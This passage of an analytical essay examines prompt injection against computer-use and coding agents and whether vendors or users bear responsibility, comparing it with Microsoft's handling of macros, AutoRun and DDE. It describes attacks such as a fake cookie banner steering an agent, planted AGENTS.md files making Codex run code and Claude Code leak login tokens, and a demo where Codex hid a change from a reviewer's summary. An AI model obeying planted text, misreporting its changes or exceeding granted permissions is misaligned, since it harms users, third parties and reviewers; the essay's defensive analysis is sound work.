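The design didn't stop every attack either. The program still relies on the second model to read the screen, and an attacker can cause that model to misread it. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner in an advertisement. The agent's plan included dismissing cookie banners, so it clicked the fake one and went to a site the attacker had chosen. They call this "branch steering", and neither of the two checks they tried reliably prevented it. However, the attacker could choose only among actions already in the plan. A plan for buying a train ticket would contain no step for running a downloaded program,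 so this attack could send the agent to the wrong site but couldn't add that step.

Seip and colleagues let the planner see the screen but cover everything a stranger could have written. Their system, SA-CUA, uses the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen, and uncovers only elements it can attribute to the site or application itself. If the task needs a value from a covered area, such as the name of a software package recommended in a forum, SA-CUA must verify it against an independent source before the planner can use it.

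The evaluation compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with the adapted CaMeL, using Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. The first two rows of the table cover 65 tasks in which the injection was presented as a necessary step.

| Result | Unprotected agent | Adapted CaMeL | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks hijacked at least once in three runs | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Same tasks completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
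| 36 ordinary desktop tasks completed, no attack | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| 99 ordinary website tasks completed, no attack | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent in tests with another planner, or 4.2 times with caching, which reuses earlier processing. Its design rules out some tasks. If a user asks for a laptop that meets some condition, and only the seller states whether it does, SA-CUA can't check independently. It also can't safely accept "follow the instructions on screen", because a stranger may have written the instructions.

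The zeros also depend on the researchers' assumptions. They assume that nobody has broken into a trusted site, and they treat GitHub as a reference source although strangers publish there. SA-CUA also doesn't guarantee confidentiality, so the agent could still post private information publicly.

Even so, these results show that designers can rule out injected instructions for some tasks if they accept an agent that does much less. But nobody has yet shown an agent with such guarantees that is as useful as an unprotected one. So when a vendor says prompt injection can't be fixed, that claim is partly about the technology and partly about how much usefulness and money the vendor is willing to give up.

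### Blocking one attack and containing the rest

Particular prompt injection attacks are much easier to stop than prompt injection in general. OpenAI, for example, aimed an update to Atlas at a newly discovered kind of injection. Vendors can fix flaws in the surrounding software more definitively. When Google fixed the search tool in Antigravity, it closed that route to code execution no matter what text an attacker planted. An attacker can look for another route, but the fix is still useful, just as it is useful to patch memory-safety bugs one at a time even though more will follow.

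Containing the harm doesn't require a model that never fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents read an attacker's text in 10,000 sessions, the attacker hijacks 1% of them, and half of the hijacked sessions reach code execution:

- 10,000 × 1% = 100 hijacked sessions
- 100 × 50% = 50 compromised machines
- with a control that stops 90% of those compromises, 50 × 10% = 5 compromised machines

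The control does not fix prompt injection, since the attacker still hijacks 100 of the 10,000 sessions, but it reduces the number of compromised machines from 50 to five. Reducing the hijack rate from 1% to 0.1% without the control would also leave five compromised machines. A vendor that did both could expect one compromise in every 20,000 sessions, if the control worked just as well against the attacks that still succeeded against the better model.

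That condition may not hold. If the control is another model, an attacker who has found text that works on the agent can keep revising it until it works on both, and a control that succeeds 90% of the time will soon fail under repeated attempts. A sandbox with no route to the user's files is harder to defeat this way. Monitoring can also help, because attackers usually have to refine an attack. David C suggests watching for the failed tool calls they produce in the process.

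In this example, the control also doesn't protect the 50 hijacked sessions that never reached code execution. An attacker might use those sessions to read the user's email or send a payment through an account that is already logged in. A sandbox can't distinguish an email the user wanted from one the attacker wanted when the agent sends both from the same account. The argument that prompt injection can't be fixed is therefore strongest for misuse of access that the task requires, and weakest for remote code execution.

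## Whether users can fairly be made responsible

Vendors who decline reports often answer that the user had agreed to the risk. Anthropic told LayerX that users choose which connectors to run, and Cursor said that customers decide what to bring into their environment. No vendor has set out the argument in full, but it seems to go like this:

- The user chose to install the agent.
- The user granted the permissions that the attacker later used.
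- The vendor warned the user that planted text could misdirect the agent.
- The user controls which projects, pages and messages the agent reads.
- So the user answers for the result, as with any third-party software.

The comparison with third-party software is somewhat persuasive. If someone downloads a game from an unknown site and it steals their passwords, few people would blame the maker of the operating system. But that user installed the attacker's program, whereas in a prompt injection the user installs the vendor's program and the attacker supplies only text. Choosing a reputable vendor doesn't protect the user if the agent obeys an attacker's text, so the argument for holding users responsible depends mostly on the permissions, the warning and the user's control over what the agent reads.

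### The case for experimental release

Anthropic released computer use early, in 2024, so that it could tackle safety problems while the stakes were low. It had rated the model at level 2 on its own scale of dangerous capabilities, and expected models at level 3 and above to pose catastrophic risks. The agent was also too clumsy for most important work, completing 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop work on which people generally score 70–75%.

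Later events partly supported this argument. Rehberger published a working attack within days, Anthropic later added classifiers, and newer Claude models resist injections much better. Most of the people taking the risk were developers, and Anthropic had told them to isolate the tool. Adults may reasonably take risks with their own machines to try something new, and withholding the product would also have had a downside.

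However, Anthropic's argument was about the stakes for society. The stakes were never low for the individual user, because a password leaked by a clumsy agent is as useful to a thief as any other. The argument also justifies a trial, in which users bear some risk and the vendor learns from what goes wrong. It is weaker for a product in general release, whose customers may not think of themselves as testers, and weaker still if the vendor declines the reports that the trial was meant to produce.

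### Choosing what the agent reads

When a user gives a computer-use agent a task, the agent chooses many of the pages it opens. Someone who asks for a cheap flight can't judge a page that the agent will open ten steps later, because nobody yet knows which page it will be.

Keeping to reputable sites protects users less than they might expect. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a study of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 sites, the files published to guide AI agents pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and published packages that would notify them when installed. Within an hour they received a notification from a machine at a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed.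 This was not prompt injection, because the site owners had published the faulty instructions themselves. But users could hardly have spotted errors that the owners had missed.

Vendors have a stronger case for holding users responsible with coding agents, which mostly work in a folder the user picked. But Forever Security's study of the Downloads folder, dated 22 October by Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), shows that picking the folder can do little to settle who is responsible.

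### The Downloads-folder study

Forever found the planted instruction file, named AGENTS.md, after its software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious package. Nobody knew how the file had reached the Downloads folder. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* explains that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save files there without asking where to put them, so a web page can add a file without the user clicking anything. Operating systems ask the user before running a downloaded program, but they don't do this for text files.

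The researchers reproduced the attack using their own web page and the customer's file. They opened Codex in the Downloads folder and gave it an unrelated task. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and then ran the program from the file's installation instructions. In most tests, the program harmlessly opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real malware only once, in an isolated virtual machine. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions ran the attacker's command in any project the user opened.

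For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file that asked the agent to send its traffic through a server they controlled. According to Help Net Security, Claude complied about half the time and handed over the user's login token, which was enough to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers could also run code in the same session. The success rates for the two products aren't directly comparable because the files asked for different things, but the researchers found Claude much harder to fool.

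These users chose to work in the Downloads folder, but they did not choose the AGENTS.md file in it. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, and it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. That trust also covers a file that a website adds later. About a quarter of the agent sessions that Forever monitored opened a browser, so the agent itself may visit the page that plants the file while nobody is watching.

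About half of Forever's customers sometimes ran a coding agent in their Downloads folder, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. Forever sells software that monitors agents, so its customers may use agents more than most people do. As TechRadar notes, the researchers only assume that a website planted the customer's file, although their tests show that one could have.

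Forever advises users not to start an agent in Downloads and to read any instruction file they didn't write. Following this advice takes little effort, and someone who knows it and ignores it bears some of the blame. But the researchers go too far in claiming that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch. Browsers on Windows and macOS already mark downloaded files as coming from the internet, so an agent could ask the user before obeying an instruction file with that mark, without the model having to recognise hostile text.

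Planted configuration files also turn up in ordinary projects. Google Cloud describes a malicious one, made for Cursor, that the security engines on the file-scanning service VirusTotal missed for several days. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows that a software library used in a project could write an AGENTS.md file. OpenAI replied that this added little to the danger of a compromised library, which can already run code. That is a fair point about the size of the risk, but the developer neither wrote the instructions nor chose to give them to Codex.

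### What a permission covers

A user who lets an agent send email has not agreed to send whatever a correspondent asks for. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tests this with emails whose senders claim an authorisation the user never gave. Such an email has no authority if the user has asked the agent only to read the inbox, but the same request may be legitimate if the user has asked the agent to act on incoming mail. Prompt Guard 2, an injection classifier, could barely tell these emails from nearly identical harmless ones, scoring 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It did poorly because the difference lay in what the user had delegated, which cannot be determined from the email alone.

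This gives vendors some support. LayerX had asked Claude to "take care of" a calendar, and a user who says that has accepted that Claude will act on calendar entries. That permission made the attack possible, but such a user would expect Claude to answer invitations or move meetings, and has not agreed to let it run a program.

Permissions may also not work as the user was told. Jones and colleagues tested an agent based on OpenAI's Operator, which works from the screen. The agent claimed to follow a policy that required the user's confirmation, but it copied personal details from a local file into a form anyway. A user who relied on that policy would have consented to something different from what happened.

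Trust prompts are weaker evidence of consent, because refusing often means not using the product. Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security that declining to trust a project makes an AI tool unusable, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". His conclusion that the prompt gives users no protection is too strong, since the prompt could still make someone think twice about a folder from a stranger. But when the agent won't start without trust, as Mindgard found with Antigravity, clicking "Trust" mainly shows that the person wanted to use the agent, not that they had judged the folder safe.

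Requests to approve a single action are more specific, but they often don't describe its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most common kind of request shows a raw command on one line, and that some products ask "Allow this action?" with no context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both).

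### Whether people read prompts and notice hijacks

Many users admit that they don't read permission requests closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Just under half said they read requests carefully, about a fifth said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 64% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The share was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among those who had not. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often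 and how long people had used agents. The survey gives little support to the idea that warnings make users more careful, though it can't show that awareness makes them less careful.

Users look less reliable in tests than in surveys. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, since most commands are safe. But Anthropic also showed dangerous commands to human testers, who caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the technology blog Hyrax. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 89%. Hightower (2026) reports that Anthropic then made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026.

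Anthropic ran this test itself and used it to justify a change to its product. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an independent experiment, found no such advantage for automated review. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, without any injection. People who approved actions one at a time blocked about six percentage points more of the unrequested actions than the automated reviewer did, a small gap for a study of this size.

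A third group in Yan's experiment set their own rules in advance and did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked about. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Some may have been happy with the extra help. But a vendor that treats every approval as informed consent will count many that users gave without checking the action against their original request.

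People are also poor at noticing that an agent has already been hijacked. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do tasks such as screening job applicants and answering email with assistants that the researchers had compromised. These were chat assistants, not agents that work from the screen. Only 8.6% of people who were shown a one-time disclaimer noticed anything odd, even counting those who were "unsure", compared with 20% of those shown a constant reminder and 25% of those shown an alert that interrupted the task when the output looked suspicious. Only 24% of the first group noticed the disclaimer. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, which makes the comparison between warnings less reliable than the low rates overall.

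Anthropic's figures support moving review from users to a classifier, but the move undercuts its argument that users had given permission. In February 2026, Anthropic defended its desktop connectors partly by saying that a victim must have let them run without prompts. Six months later, it told users of a different product, Claude Code, that automated review was at least as safe as their own. A vendor can't fairly call users careless for turning off prompts if its own testers caught only about one dangerous command in seven.

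Users do seem to exercise judgement when they understand what they are approving. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Approving a plan is therefore better evidence of what the user wanted than approving a single request. But this also supports the case against holding users responsible, because an injected step won't normally appear in a plan the user approved before the agent read the attacker's text.

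### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Responsibility can be assigned on grounds other than consent. In the 1970s the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should often fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", or "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Making that party pay gives it a reason to prevent the harm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hijacks cost an agent's 500,000 users $5 million a year, or $10 each, and that some precaution would prevent 80% of this loss:

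- if the vendor can build it into the product for $1 million a year, it saves $4 million for $1 million
- if each user has to spend an hour on it, worth $30, it saves $4 million for $15 million

If users bear the loss, each would have to spend $30 to save $8, so a sensible user does nothing. The vendor won't spend the $1 million either, unless customers choose products on security or somebody makes it pay. The harm then continues even though preventing it would be cheap.

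Different parties are best placed to take different precautions:

| Party | What it can do most cheaply | What it can't readily do |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Train the model, run classifiers, repair reported flaws | Know which files and accounts matter to each customer |
| Deploying developer | Isolate the machine, set safe defaults, block dangerous actions in its own application | Retrain the model or see attacks on other companies' products |
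| End user | Withhold accounts the task doesn't need, avoid high-risk tasks | Vet pages in advance, read every command, build a sandbox |

The companies behind Codex, Claude Code and Antigravity are each both model vendor and developer, so they can take both sets of precautions. OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, as of March 2026, says that by default the agent runs without network access and, on a user's own computer, a sandbox typically limits it to the current workspace. OpenAI makes these choices for every user who doesn't change the settings.

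Leaving such choices to users requires far more work from them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because the user has to configure each new capability. However, a sandbox can also leave users with fewer actions to approve. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Anthropic found that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

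Under this principle, a developer with a sandbox can more fairly be held responsible than a consumer with a laptop. A developer who tests a website in a disposable container, with a test account, loses little if an attacker hijacks the agent, so Anthropic's request that developers isolate its computer-use tool is fair, at least to those who know how.

An agent on a consumer's laptop gets whatever access the user already has, such as logged-in websites, secret keys and personal files. *TClone* (2026) calls this "ambient authority". In its measurements, an ordinary machine exposed more than 100,000 files and over 400 system calls (requests a program can make to the operating system). Typical desktop tasks needed only about a quarter of the calls and a tiny fraction of the files. A consumer has no practical way to work out which files and calls are needed, but a vendor can measure this once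 and limit the agent accordingly.

### People who agreed to nothing

A user can accept risks only on their own behalf. An inbox contains other people's messages, and a company laptop may give access to customers' records. None of these people installed the agent or saw a warning.

In NVIDIA's demonstration, the planted instructions made Codex add a five-minute delay to a program and leave the change out of the summary that a reviewer would read. NVIDIA used a delay because it was easy to see, but an attacker could choose something worse. The harm would then fall on the reviewer and the program's users, although somebody else had granted the permission.

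Third parties can do almost nothing to prevent such harm, so the duty has to fall on the vendor, the developer or the user. The user sometimes deserves a share of it. For example, an employee who connects an agent to a customer database against company rules creates a risk the vendor could not have known about. But that employee is at fault for exposing other people's data, and the employee's decision to click "Trust" does not reduce the customers' claims.

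### How cloud providers share responsibility

When Cursor defended its decision on Mindgard's report, it borrowed the term "shared responsibility model" from cloud computing. Under that model, a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers' systems apart. A customer who rents a virtual machine updates its operating system, decides who has access and protects the data on it. If the customer rents a managed database instead, the provider updates the operating system. Each side is responsible for what it controls and can find out its duties in advance.

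The cloud model has not stopped customers from making mistakes. For years, companies accidentally left files in Amazon's storage service open to the public. Amazon could have insisted that access settings were the customer's job, but in 2023 it began blocking public access to new storage by default. Customers could still change the setting, but those who did nothing were protected from this mistake.

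Cursor's statement names the customer's duties but is much less specific about what Cursor guarantees when a customer opens a hostile project. Dividing responsibility as cloud providers do would also mean listing the vendor's duties, such as enforcing the sandbox, checking where a file link leads before writing to it, and asking before the agent obeys instructions from a downloaded file. The vendor would also have to train the model to resist planted text, because customers can't. Vendors can't guarantee that this training will always work, but they can commit to testing the model and publishing the results. Customers would keep the duties they can perform, such as leaving the protections on and keeping the agent out of accounts it doesn't need.

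## How software vendors handled remote-code-execution reports

Makers of conventional software once gave researchers much the same answers that AI vendors give now: that an attack was only theoretical, that it needed a careless user, or that the product was working as designed. Most eventually treated remote code execution (RCE) as a defect and patched it, but they were slower to act on features meant to run code. Microsoft left Office macros, Windows AutoRun, and DDE (an old way for Office documents to fetch data from other programs) open to attackers for years. These features worked as designed when attackers used them, so they are a closer parallel to a hijacked agent than a programming error is.

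### How RCE reports came to count as defects

In the 1990s, vendors often told researchers who reported a flaw that nobody could exploit it in practice. Some researchers responded by publishing working attacks on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. L0pht, a group of hackers in Boston, took "making the theoretical practical" as its slogan. Publishing every detail, which supporters called "full disclosure", pushed vendors to act but also gave attackers instructions. By late 2001 the dispute over full disclosure had lasted almost a decade, according to *Microsoft's responsible vulnerability disclosure, the new non-issue*, a critic's reply to Microsoft.

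The critic was answering Scott Culp, who managed the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that handles reports of flaws in Microsoft's products. Over the previous year, several worms (programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves) had done billions of dollars of damage. Culp's *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) blamed researchers for "arming" the people who wrote them. Each of these worms exploited flaws for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code and file names.

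Culp accepted that the worms depended on flaws in the software, but he thought it unrealistic to expect vendors to remove every flaw. "Security vulnerabilities are here to stay," he wrote. OpenAI said something similar about prompt injection in 2025. But Culp took it for granted that vendors would patch each reported flaw, and pointed out that patches for the flaws the worms used had been available for as much as a year. Few customers had installed them, and he conceded that Microsoft needed to make patching easier.

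His evidence shows that publication helped the attackers. It doesn't refute the main argument for full disclosure, which was that the threat of publication made vendors write patches faster. Crypto-Gram (2001), the security expert Bruce Schneier's newsletter, accused Microsoft of leading an effort to restrict information about vulnerabilities.

Three months after Culp's essay, on 15 January 2002, Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo that put more of the responsibility on the company. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reproduces it in full. Gates wrote that Microsoft had made its products compelling by adding features, but that when it had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". He said products should be secure "right out of the box" and customers should get fixes automatically. According to a slide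 from USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): "Trustworthy Computing"*, which cites the New York Times, 7,000 Microsoft programmers were to stop development that February for security training.

Contemporaries were sceptical. Gates cited Microsoft's changes to its email program, Outlook, as a good example of putting security first. The Register replied that it had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" to get that simple change, which stopped malicious attachments from running automatically. *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002) proposed judging Microsoft by what it did afterwards.

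Vendors and researchers then developed routines for handling flaws. In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing most of its patches on one day a month so that administrators could plan for them, and it still uses the second Tuesday. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. The team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. Netscape had paid for reports of bugs in its browser as early as 1995, but bounties spread slowly, and Microsoft launched its first in 2013.

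These routines work only if the vendor agrees there is something to fix. A 90-day deadline gives a vendor time to write a patch, so it serves no purpose when the vendor says it won't write one.

### Office macros: two decades of warnings

A macro is a small program stored in an Office document. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) describes one macro that unmerges every cell in a spreadsheet and another that saves a workbook with the time in its name. Macros can also download malware. The Concept virus, which spread through Word macros, appeared in 1995, according to SC Media.

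Microsoft kept macros easy to enable because people used them for work. Office 2007 disabled macros from unknown sources by default, but it showed a notification bar above the document from which the user could turn them on. Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* lists maintaining user productivity among its design principles, and explains that the bar let people start working on a document without first making a security decision. The warning was fairly good because it covered what the risk was, why it mattered and what the user could do about it.

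Users could still turn the macros on with a click, so attackers only had to persuade them to do it. Kellie Eickmeyer of Microsoft acknowledged in 2022 that people "unknowingly enable" malicious macros, which can lead to malware and data loss. IT Brew reports that 82% of the incidents Expel classed as leading up to ransomware in early 2022 began with macro-enabled Word documents or zipped JavaScript files. Netskope had recently reported that malicious Office files made up 31% of the malware downloads it blocked. Neither figure isolates macros, since Expel combined them with JavaScript and an Office file can be malicious in other ways.

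In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet. The rollout began with preview users on 12 April. Microsoft then withdrew the change from ordinary users "based on feedback", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022), and restarted the rollout on 27 July. The slowest of the main update channels received the change in January 2023. Sophos calculated in *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* that the change had taken Microsoft 20 years, or closer to 25.

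The block depends on the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to files from the internet. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Office runs macros in a labeled file only if the file is in a folder designated as trusted, a trusted publisher has signed the macros, an administrator's policy allows them, or the user enabled them in that file before the change. If none of these applies, Office blocks the macros and shows a banner with no button to enable them. To run them, the user has to open the file's properties and tick "Unblock".

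Microsoft therefore kept the feature and removed the one-click approval. Administrators could already block internet macros by policy, so the main change was to the default when no policy was set. In 2025, Microsoft made a similar change to ActiveX controls, another kind of active content in documents. Brinkmann (2025) reports in *About “The ActiveX content in this file is blocked” messages* that Office stopped offering to enable them from the prompt.

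### AutoRun: a restriction that was not a "security update"

With AutoRun, Windows started a program specified on a disc or drive when someone inserted it. Software companies used the feature to launch installers. Worms had also been using it to spread on USB sticks for more than a decade by the time Microsoft restricted it, according to The Register (2011).

In February 2009 Microsoft released an update that fixed the setting for turning AutoRun off, which had not worked properly in Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. The update did not turn AutoRun off for anyone who had left it on. Microsoft said its advisory "does not address a specific security vulnerability" (The Register, 2009), although the advisory cites a CVE for the faulty setting (Microsoft, 2009). Microsoft had promised users that they could turn AutoRun off, so it treated the setting's failure as a vulnerability, but it treated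 AutoRun starting an attacker's program as normal operation.

Two months later Microsoft announced that Windows would stop offering to run programs from USB drives. Microsoft's *Changes in Windows to meet changes in threat landscape* (2009) attributes the decision to a rise since the start of that year in malware that abused AutoRun, the best known of which was the Conficker worm. Cohen's *Improvements to AutoPlay* describes how some of this malware misled users by using AutoRun to add a harmless-looking option to the dialog Windows showed when they plugged in a drive.

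Windows 7 shipped with the restriction. Users of older versions could download it from 25 August 2009 if they knew to look for it, but Microsoft did not send it out through automatic updating until 8 February 2011. In *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*, Shostack (2011) explained that the restricted feature had "very real positive uses" and that Microsoft had not wanted to shut it off without consulting other companies, some of which needed time to change their devices.

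Shostack also explained why Microsoft labelled this a "non-security update". The company used "vulnerability" to mean accidental functionality that lets someone violate a system's security, and AutoRun was intentional. It also expected a security update to fix a problem and all its known variants, but this update left AutoRun working on CDs and DVDs. Microsoft judged that malware on discs would spread less, because people burn discs less often than they plug in USB sticks.

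An AI vendor could make both arguments about prompt injection, since agents are meant to act on what they read and no update covers every variant. Microsoft restricted AutoRun despite both arguments. It sent users a partial fix for something it refused to call a vulnerability, and the fix seems to have worked.

Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that infections by malware that uses AutoRun, per computer scanned, were 59% lower on Windows XP and 74% lower on Windows Vista in May 2011 than in 2010. eWeek (2011) gives declines for particular versions, from 62% on XP Service Pack 3 to over 82% on Vista Service Pack 2. The Register reports that such infections fell from a peak of about 1.8 million in June 2010 to just over 400,000 in May 2011. That is a fall of about 78%, but measuring from a peak tends to exaggerate a decline.

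These figures don't isolate the effect of the update. Shostack noted that much of this malware also spread in other ways, so Microsoft could count the infected computers but couldn't tell how many had been infected through AutoRun. Other changes in the same months could also have reduced infections. The decline didn't end the problem either, since Poremba (2012), in *Old Malware Problem Resurfaces*, reported AutoRun malware returning 18 months later. Even so, a fall of this size soon after Microsoft changed the default on existing machines is good evidence that the default mattered.

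### DDE: from "a feature" to disabled in 11 weeks

Dynamic Data Exchange (DDE) dates from 1987 and lets one program pass data to another, so that a Word document can show figures from a spreadsheet. In 2017 the security firm SensePost found that a Word document could also use DDE to start other programs without a macro. According to the disclosure timeline in SensePost's *Macro-less Code Exec in MSWord* (2017), the firm reported this to Microsoft on 23 August, and Microsoft reproduced it the same day. On 26 September Microsoft replied that DDE was a feature and that it would take no further action, though it would consider a change for the next version. SensePost published its findings on 9 October.

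In CyberScoop's *Researchers say this attack is a bad bug*, Sergio Caltagirone, formerly Microsoft's head of threat intelligence, defended the decision. He defined a vulnerability as a way to make a product do something it isn't supposed to do. DDE supported legitimate work, he argued, and switching it off would break any business process that relied on it. Dominic White of SensePost answered that attackers don't care about the distinction between a vulnerability and a legitimate feature. He called it "shorthand for Microsoft's internal risk decision criteria", which outsiders could only guess at.

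Both had a point. Caltagirone was right that removing a feature has a downside that repairing a programming error usually doesn't. But that downside had to be weighed against the danger, and calling DDE a feature didn't show which was greater.

CyberScoop reports that researchers found the technique in a phishing attack the day after SensePost published it. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft issues advisory mitigating DDE attacks* reports that by November, criminals spreading the Locky ransomware and spies linked to Russia had used it too. Culp would probably have blamed SensePost. White argued that criminals had already had plenty of time to exploit DDE because earlier researchers had written about it, and that publishing helped defenders more than attackers.

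On 8 November, Microsoft published advice on turning off automatic updating of linked data. Microsoft (2017) stressed that an attacker would have to convince the user to leave a protected viewing mode and "click through one or more additional prompts". On 12 December, Microsoft released an update that disabled DDE in Word by default. Microsoft (2017) called the update a "defense-in-depth measure" and did not explain the change, but the attacks in the intervening weeks are the most likely reason for it.

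The update also offered a middle setting that let Word exchange data with programs already running but not start new ones. Kolsek (2017), in *42 Days After Our Micropatch*, points out that his company, 0patch, had released an unofficial patch with almost the same effect six weeks earlier. Elastic's *Bug feature debate back yet again* had also argued that DDE, unlike macros, could be made safe without becoming less useful. Microsoft had at first treated DDE as a single feature to keep or remove, even though the dangerous part could be separated from the useful part.

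Microsoft took much longer to change Excel than Word because Excel relied on DDE to open documents. In January 2018 it gave Excel users a way to restrict DDE but left the default unchanged. It stopped Excel from starting other programs through DDE in new versions of Office 365 in August 2019, and in every supported version in January 2022, more than four years after disabling DDE in Word.

| Feature | Microsoft's first reason | What came before the change | Default restriction | Figures or reports on abuse |
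|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office macros | People need them for work, and a bar warns of the risk | Years of malware that users enabled with a click | Macros in internet files blocked from July 2022 | Macro documents or zipped JavaScript began 82% of Expel's pre-ransomware incidents in early 2022 |
| Windows AutoRun | It works as designed and has legitimate uses | Conficker and other worms in 2009 | USB drives excluded in Windows 7, and by automatic update in February 2011 | Infections per scanned computer down 59% on XP and 74% on Vista by May 2011 |
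| DDE in Word | It is a feature, and the victim must click through prompts | Attacks by criminals and spies from October 2017 | Disabled in December 2017 | Attackers used it within a day of publication |

### What Microsoft promises to fix

White's complaint that outsiders could only guess at Microsoft's criteria became less true the following year, at least for Windows. In June 2018, Microsoft released draft criteria for deciding which vulnerabilities it would fix, and it published the first full version that September. Microsoft (2018) said it wanted researchers and customers to know what to expect.

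Under its criteria, if a flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to release a security update or guidance for supported versions of Windows, "where commercially reasonable". Otherwise it will consider a change for the next version, though it may make exceptions.

Microsoft names ten security boundaries and states what each should prevent. For example, an unauthorised website must not be able to reach the code and data of the Edge browser's sandbox, and one virtual machine must not be able to reach another's data. Anything Microsoft hasn't named is not a boundary by default. In Microsoft's view, an administrator who gains control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, has not crossed a boundary, because administrators already control the machine's security.

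Microsoft also intends to fix flaws in a listed set of security features, such as disk encryption, that are meant to have no built-in gaps. It makes no such commitment for "defense-in-depth" features, which make attacks harder but have known limits. These include User Account Control, the dialog that asks for an administrator's consent to system-wide changes, and the Mark of the Web. The macro block of 2022 therefore relies on the Mark of the Web, whose failures Microsoft doesn't promise to fix. Microsoft may still pay for reports about some of these features, much as OpenAI pays for reports of hijacks that it doesn't have to call vulnerabilities.

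Microsoft reasons that bypassing one of these features isn't enough to do harm, because the attacker must also find a flaw in a security boundary or use another technique, such as tricking the user.

By this standard, AI vendors have good reason not to promise that a model will resist every injection. A model's training, an injection classifier and a confirmation dialog all make attacks harder without ruling them out, so they resemble defence-in-depth features. But Microsoft assumes that there is a stronger protection behind such features. When an agent runs on a user's own laptop without a sandbox, an attacker who gets past the model and the dialog may face no further protection. The attacker can also succeed by tricking the agent, without having to trick the user.

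Under the criteria, a vendor that called the model's resistance to prompt injection defence in depth would have to name the boundary that limits the damage, such as a sandbox or a list of files the agent cannot touch, and commit to fixing flaws that let an attacker cross it. Researchers would then know which reports the vendor would accept. A trust prompt would be a poor boundary because it records the user's decision about a folder but doesn't restrict what the agent does there.

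Publishing a list of security boundaries makes a vendor's decisions more predictable but does not require it to fix more vulnerabilities. Microsoft chooses its own boundaries and can leave out anything that would be expensive to defend. Users also tend to assume that a permission dialog is a firm barrier, and few of them read servicing criteria.

### Memory-safety bugs: patching a class nobody eliminated

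Memory-safety bugs are a kind of flaw that vendors had to handle but couldn't eliminate. A program might set aside space for a 64-character name and then copy in whatever a stranger sends. In languages such as C and C++, nothing automatically stops a 200-character name from overwriting the memory next to that space. If that memory determines which instruction the program runs next, the attacker may be able to take control.

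Programmers have known about the danger of memory-safety bugs for decades and still write them. In 2019 a Microsoft engineer reported that these bugs accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year. Vendors still patched them one at a time, and did not treat the likelihood of more bugs as a reason to leave known ones unfixed.

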